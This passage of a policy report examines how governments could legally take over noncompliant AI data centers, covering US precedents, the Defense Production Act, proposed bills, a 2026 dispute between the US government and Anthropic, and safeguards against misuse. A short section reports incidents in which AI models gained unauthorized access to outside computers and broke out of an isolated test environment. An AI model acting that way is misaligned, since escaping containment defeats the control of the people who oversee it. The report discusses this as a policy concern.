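Some governments have part of the legal authority needed to take over a noncompliant AI data center. China requires companies that sell data center services to hold a telecommunications license, which its regulators can revoke. The US Commerce Department can preapprove foreign data centers to receive advanced chips, subject to security and reporting conditions. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission fine the developer of a general-purpose model and order it to restrict or withdraw the model, but the act doesn't require a license for the data center where the model runs. None of these rules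 provides for appointing a new manager. Australia's government can act directly on some data centers' computers, but only during a serious cyber incident.

In June 2026 President Trump signed an order setting up a process for AI developers to share models with the US government before release, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. The process is voluntary, so a developer that ignores it breaks no enforceable rule.

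### Seizing a data center without a new law

A president who wanted to take over a US data center today would first have to deal with *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). In April of that year, during the Korean War, steelworkers were about to strike, and President Harry Truman feared the army would run short of weapons. He ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take possession of most of the country's steel mills and keep them running. Sawyer told the companies' presidents to stay on as managers for the government.

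The companies sued, and within two months the Supreme Court ruled against Truman by six votes to three. Justice Hugo Black wrote for the majority that the president's power had to come from an act of Congress or the Constitution. No statute authorized the seizure, and Truman's position as commander in chief did not let him take private property to stop a strike at home. In 1947, Congress had considered giving presidents a similar power and decided against it.

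Lawyers now rely more on a separate opinion by Justice Robert Jackson. He thought a president has the most power when acting with Congress's authorization and the least when acting against Congress's wishes. If Congress has been silent, the president's power depends on the circumstances. Jackson thought Truman had acted against Congress's wishes.

Like Truman's seizure of the steel mills, a presidential order to take over the example facility would have no authorization from Congress. Congress has written takeover powers for banks and nuclear plants, so an operator could argue that Congress would have written one for data centers if it wanted one. The government could answer that Congress has not decided, since its failure to pass a bill is weak evidence of what it wants. The case would therefore be less clear than Truman's, but the operator would still have a good chance of getting an injunction.

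Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950 to help the government obtain what it needs for national defense. The act originally let the president requisition property, under conditions that Truman's lawyers admitted he had not met. Congress let that power expire in 1953.

The act's main remaining power lets the president require a company to accept a government contract and fill it before its other customers' contracts. The president can also allocate materials, services and facilities for national defense, which the act defines broadly enough to include protecting critical infrastructure. Other parts of the act let the government finance production and demand information. President Biden used the information power in a 2023 executive order that made companies report large training runs and computing clusters, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Most of the act's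 powers expire unless Congress renews them.

At the example facility, the government could use the act to order computing time for a defense project, and the operator would have to put that work ahead of the main tenant's. But the same executives would still run the site. If they willfully refused the order, they could face a year in prison and a $10,000 fine.

A government lawyer might argue that a power to allocate "facilities" includes giving a data center to a new operator. This argument is probably weak, because Congress put requisitioning in a separate part of the act and then let it expire.

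The Selective Service Act of 1948 still lets the president seize a plant whose owner refuses certain priority orders for articles or materials for the armed forces or the nuclear program. Rented computing time is arguably neither an article nor a material, and an operator can break its license conditions without refusing any order.

**Emergency economic powers.** The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets a president declare an emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad, then block dealings in property in which a foreign country or citizen has an interest. This could freeze a foreign owner's shares in a data center, but it would not supply anyone to run the machines. The government can take ownership of property only during armed hostilities or after an attack, and only from foreigners who were involved.

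In February 2026 the Supreme Court held that this act's power to regulate imports doesn't include a power to impose tariffs. A court that reads the act this narrowly probably wouldn't find a general takeover power in it either. The act is of very little use if the example facility's operator is American and has no foreign investors. The government could order a foreign buyer to sell the site, as it did with MineOne, but that power depends on who the buyer is and on the security risk, so it doesn't cover ordinary license breaches.

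Under existing US law, asking a court to appoint a receiver is more promising than issuing a presidential order. But the government would still need a rule that the operator had broken, and Congress has not written one for AI data centers.

### What the proposed laws would allow

The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, has published two model laws for members of Congress to borrow from. Its *Model Legislation* (2024) presents a draft with permits, hardware monitoring, changes to civil liability, a dedicated government office and emergency powers. The group's overview doesn't list a receiver, a replacement operator or a sale process among its main policies. Emergency powers could help an authority stop a dangerous system quickly, but it would need more than those powers to keep the data center's other tenants connected.

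The Center for AI Policy's *Model Legislation* (2025) introduces a successor, the Responsible AI Act, aimed at risks that could kill millions of people or cause civilization to collapse. The group called the draft relatively ambitious but said it would work with offices that wanted only a small part of it. A takeover clause would fit well in a law with permits, since the government could enforce the permits' conditions.

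Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced S. 2938, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, in September 2025. The bill would create a testing program in the Department of Energy for AI systems trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers would have to take part and hand over code, training data or model weights on request. A developer that refused, or anyone who released a system without complying, would pay at least $1 million a day.

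The program would also have to develop options for managing superintelligence, "including potential nationalization or other strategic measures". Congress would receive these options to consider, but the bill wouldn't let the energy secretary nationalize anything. It also doesn't provide for a receiver, a replacement operator or a sale process.

S. 2938 would apply mainly to companies that design, own or substantially modify advanced AI systems. An operator that only rented machines to a developer would probably avoid most of the bill's duties. Within 360 days, the energy secretary would have to recommend licensing requirements and propose ways to monitor AI hardware and cloud computing. Those recommendations could become the basis for a data center license.

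Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026 as S. 5493 and H.R. 10538. It would permanently ban systems that surpass humans at most mental tasks, or that could plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment. It would also pause work on systems trained with at least 10^25 operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and rules. After the pause, developers and sellers of advanced AI would need a charter from the department (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*).

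The example facility is big enough to cross these thresholds. An Nvidia H100 does roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second in training. At that rate, the main tenant's 40,000 chips could perform 10^25 operations in about a week and 10^26 in about ten weeks.

Under the bill described in Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, a company that broke the law could lose its authorization to operate, and the government could confiscate intellectual property and other assets connected to the violation. The department could also order a company to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet, modify it or disable it. People who recklessly broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years.

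*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, an early summary of the bill by its sponsors, Sanders and Casar, calls the penalty for companies the "corporate death penalty". MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) explains this as dissolving the company and canceling its charter. Before the bill's text came out, Sanders's office did not explain how the penalty would work or whether a company's assets would be liquidated, according to The Daily Wire.

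The sponsors' summary doesn't mention a receiver, a replacement operator or a sale process, but the penalties could lead a court to appoint a receiver. When a company is dissolved, a court can appoint a receiver to sell its property and pay its creditors. Federal forfeiture laws also let judges appoint receivers to preserve property that the government wants to confiscate.

Neither kind of receiver would necessarily keep the tenants' work running. At the example facility, the government could confiscate little from the operator because most of the valuable property belongs to the chip owner and the landlord, and forfeiture law usually gives innocent owners a way to keep their property.

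Sanders has also introduced two related bills. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) would stop construction of new data centers until Congress passes safeguards. The other bill would give the public 50% of the largest AI companies, according to his office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. Reason (2026) objects that this bill would also cover companies such as Tesla, Nvidia and Dell. The moratorium concerns sites that don't exist yet, and the ownership bill would apply whether or not a company had broken a rule, so neither is a law for taking over noncompliant data centers.

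### The bills after the November 2026 elections

Neither S. 2938 nor the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act has become law. S. 2938 was referred to committee the day Hawley introduced it, and *S. 2938*, an entry on the bill-tracking site Legisletter, lists no later action and no floor debate as of June 2026. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Sanders and Casar, also remains in committee, according to Tom's Guide. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reported that it faced long odds in a Republican-controlled Congress even before the elections.

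The current Congress can vote on these bills until the newly elected one takes office on January 3, 2027. Any bill that has not passed by then lapses, and a member would have to reintroduce it.

Trump could still veto a bill from a new Congress until January 2029, and overriding him would take two-thirds of both chambers. In September he repeated his opposition to what he called a "globalist scheme to control" AI, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). A takeover law might be easier to pass than a ban because it would keep data centers running, but many opponents of a ban would also dislike letting the government remove a company's management.

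### The argument for a takeover power

The argument for giving a licensing authority this power has four premises:

1. Keeping a data center running has public value even if its operator has broken the rules.
2. The fault lies with the operator's management, so new managers can correct it.
3. Someone else can run the site.
4. Operators are more likely to obey if they could lose control of the site.

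The first three premises support using the power at a particular site, while the fourth would support having it even if the authority never used it.

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology policy think tank, opposes the Sanders and Casar bill because it thinks more capable AI could speed up medical research, raise productivity and lower costs (ITIF, 2026). If that is right, closing a large data center would delay some of these benefits. Sanders and Casar think the most advanced AI work is itself the danger, so they would presumably rather the chips sat idle than did that work.

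The two sides may agree about much of the work at the example facility other than the main tenant's training run. According to Roll Call, Casar said that his bill would not pause all AI systems and was enthusiastic about AI's potential for medicine. The public-value premise is therefore easier to defend for a hospital's software than for the training run. The draft clause earlier in this report requires the authority to list which jobs may continue, so the authority would not have to treat the whole site as either valuable or dangerous.

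If the fault lies with management, new managers can admit inspectors, correct false reports and stop a forbidden job. They may have more trouble if the model itself is the problem. MeriTalk describes several incidents in 2026 in which AI systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta gained access to outside computers without permission. OpenAI's models broke out of an isolated test environment, while one of Meta's models reached the internet because someone had misconfigured a test.

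A new manager could have fixed Meta's configuration, but changing managers would not change a model that looks for ways out of its test environment. The new manager might also understand the model less well than the people they replaced. In such a case, the authority needs to stop the model, whoever runs the site.

Finding a replacement operator is difficult, particularly when the old operator controls the software. An opinion column, Blaze Media's *Bern notice*, casts doubt on whether the federal government could even regulate frontier AI competently, citing the Postal Service's $9 billion net loss and Amtrak's $598.4 million adjusted operating loss in fiscal year 2025.

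Those losses do not prove that an AI regulator would fail, as the column acknowledges. The Postal Service and Amtrak have to provide some services that lose money, so their losses are a poor measure of how well they are run. A better reason for doubt is that nobody has yet tried to run a large AI data center against its operator's wishes.

Some engineers who worry about a training run might help a manager who came to stop it. Several current employees of AI companies supported the Sanders and Casar bill, according to the Los Angeles Times, including a safety researcher at OpenAI and a software engineer at Google DeepMind. But the authority couldn't count on enough such engineers working at the site it took over.

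**Better compliance.** An authority might want to threaten an operator with losing control of its site because that would be harder to treat as a business expense than the fines in S. 2938. A fine of $1 million a day would be more than three times the example operator's daily profit, but it would be an ordinary business expense at Colossus 1, which reportedly earns about $40 million a day in rent. The bill allows larger fines, but an operator that expects to delay payment in court might still not comply.

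An operator that expects inspectors to trigger a takeover has more reason to hide problems from them. It could also move its administrator accounts abroad, or write control software that only its own engineers can maintain, so that any takeover would fail. The authority could reduce these incentives by treating prompt reporting as a reason not to take over and by testing the standby operator every year.

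It is hard to know whether the threat of a takeover would improve compliance on balance. Threatening to imprison executives might work better because it targets the people who make the decisions, while a takeover also costs shareholders money, and they may not have known about the breach.

Even if all four premises are true, the argument assumes that officials would use the power only against operators that deserve it.

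### The government's dispute with Anthropic

In 2026 the US government threatened to use very strong powers against Anthropic, the AI company that makes the Claude models, over a contract dispute. Anthropic had a Defense Department agreement worth up to $200 million. The company allowed many military uses of Claude but refused to let the department use it for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons.

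In February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic a few days to accept any lawful use. He threatened that if it refused, he would cancel the agreement, declare the company a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it comply. Anthropic refused. On February 27 Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that he was designating the company a supply-chain risk.

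The Defense Department said it had no intention of using Claude for the two purposes Anthropic objected to. It maintained that elected officials and military commanders should decide which lawful operations to carry out, and that a supplier should not have a veto. Government lawyers also argued that a company willing to restrict its model might disable or change it during a military operation.

Anthropic said current AI models were not reliable enough to control fully autonomous weapons, and that surveillance law had not kept up with what AI can do. It called the government's measures illegal punishment for its public views. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said Hegseth's threats contradicted each other, because one treated Claude as a danger to national security while another treated it as essential.

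Anthropic sued in March. On March 26 Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, temporarily blocked the government's measures, finding that they were probably unlawful retaliation. In April a federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation, made under a different statute, while it considered Anthropic's challenge.

This dispute is limited evidence about data center takeovers because Anthropic was not accused of breaking a license, and the government did not use the Defense Production Act or put anyone in charge of the company. The department had a reasonable concern about relying on a supplier whose terms it disliked, although it could buy from other companies.

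But the dispute shows that officials may threaten an AI company with a law that Congress wrote for another purpose. If a law had allowed takeovers whenever they were in "the public interest", Hegseth could have threatened a takeover too. He might not have needed to carry it out, because a company that fears losing its data centers has a strong reason to give in.

### What a government could gain

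A takeover could also give officials computing power they want. The example facility draws about as much power as the Department of Energy's three largest supercomputers combined, and Abilene draws more than eight times as much. Getting money from Congress to build that capacity could take years, so officials might be tempted to find a serious breach and take over a facility instead.

The model weights may be worth more to a government than the chips. In 2025, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued that very capable AI could help a small group seize power. Coups and abuses of power usually require many soldiers and officials to cooperate, and some may refuse. If AI systems could do their work, a leader would need fewer people to cooperate.

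On this view, a takeover that gives a president control of a frontier model could be more dangerous than the breach that justified it. This depends on future AI systems being able to do much more of a government's work than they can now. A company's executives could also misuse these systems, and Sanders argues that a few executives should not write their own rules. A takeover law should therefore make it possible to remove an operator without giving its computing power or its tenants' models to whoever ordered the removal.

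### Would the safeguards work?

The draft clause defines its triggers, such as locking out inspectors, and none of them occurred in the Anthropic dispute. But an authority could get around the list by adding a license condition that requires companies to accept any lawful government request, then treating a refusal as a breach.

The statute should therefore also list what license conditions may cover, such as security, inspections, reporting and bans on certain training. It should forbid conditions about a company's political views or which customers it serves, apart from security and sanctions rules. A fixed list will miss some dangers nobody has foreseen. In those cases the authority could be allowed to stop a job briefly, which gives officials much less to gain than taking over the site.

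The Supreme Court has allowed a takeover before a hearing when delay could do serious harm. In *Fahey v. Mallonee* (1947), it upheld a federal regulator's power to appoint a conservator for a savings association and hold the hearing afterwards, noting how hard it would be to preserve customers' confidence during an investigation. But in *United States v. James Daniel Good Real Property* (1993), it held that the government normally has to give an owner notice and a hearing before seizing a house for forfeiture, because a house can't be moved or hidden.

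Nobody can hide a data center's building, but someone could copy its model weights in a few minutes. A training run of 10^25 operations could also finish during a week's wait for a hearing.

The authority could ask a judge for two separate orders. The first could immediately require the operator to stop a named job, preserve the encryption keys and limit outgoing traffic. Federal judges can already issue temporary restraining orders without hearing the other side, normally for up to 14 days. The judge could then hear the operator before deciding whether to issue the second order, which would change who controls the site. A takeover before the hearing would be justified only if the operator disobeyed the first order or was plainly about to.

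Anthropic got an injunction from Judge Lin 27 days after Hegseth's announcement. That is quick for a court, but if the government had wrongly taken over a data center, it would have had plenty of time to copy everything on it. A hearing after the takeover can return the building to its owner, but it can't undo what people learned from the owner's models.

A body independent of the agency that accuses the operator should choose the new manager. Making the agency formally independent may not be enough in the United States, because if it had a single director, the president could probably remove that person at will under *Collins v. Yellen*.

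A federal judge is harder to pressure, because judges serve for life. The Nexperia case also suggests that courts are less likely to use a takeover as leverage in negotiations. The Dutch minister suspended his order partly to help talks with China, while the court kept its measures in place. But a judge might know little about computing clusters, so the authority should prepare a list of qualified managers before any dispute begins. The judge could then choose one with advice from an independent engineer.

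The six-month limit on the Rosneft trusteeship failed because the ministry that wanted to keep control could renew the order. The draft clause's limit is better because only a court can extend the takeover, and only once. The legislature could still change the law, as Germany's did.

Limiting the money could make the deadline more credible. If the industry fund could pay for at most 360 days, officials who wanted to stay longer would have to publicly ask the legislature for more money. The fund could run out just before a sale, so the judge should be able to release a small reserve to finish it.

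**Limits on using the tenant's models.** The law should forbid the manager and the government from copying, running or changing a tenant's model without the tenant's consent. Compliance is hard to check because someone who controls the machines could misuse a model before anyone notices. The law should therefore let tenants keep their own encryption keys and give an outside auditor a continuous record of who used which machines and how much data left the building.

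Some chips can also keep data encrypted while they work on it, which makes spying harder for the people who run the site. Researchers have defeated this protection on some servers by attaching equipment between the processor and the memory, and an appointed manager would have the physical access to do the same. The protection is still useful because someone who could otherwise copy data quietly would have to break it deliberately, but it should not replace the auditor.

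The Defense Production Act could create a loophole in a takeover law that forbids the licensing authority to use the chips for its own projects. The Defense Department could still send the new manager a priority order for computing time, and a manager who owes the job to the government might not want to contest it. The law should bar such orders during a takeover unless the judge finds that no other supplier can do the work.

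**A planned exit.** Officials could follow every rule during a takeover and still misuse it at the end by selling the site cheaply to a political ally. In the TikTok case, the law let the president decide whether a sale qualified, which gave him great influence over who could buy. In this report's earlier auction example, cutting the approved bidders from ten to two lowered the average price by about $97 million. An authority that approved its friends and excluded its critics could give the winner a gain of that size without paying anyone.

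The manager should have to file an exit plan with the judge within 30 days. The plan should set out what the owner must do to get the site back, which buyers may bid if the owner fails to do so, and how the tenants would leave if nobody buys. The judge should publish the final price and decide disputes over who may bid. If a rejected bidder can show that it met the license conditions, the sale should wait until the judge has heard why the authority turned the bidder down.
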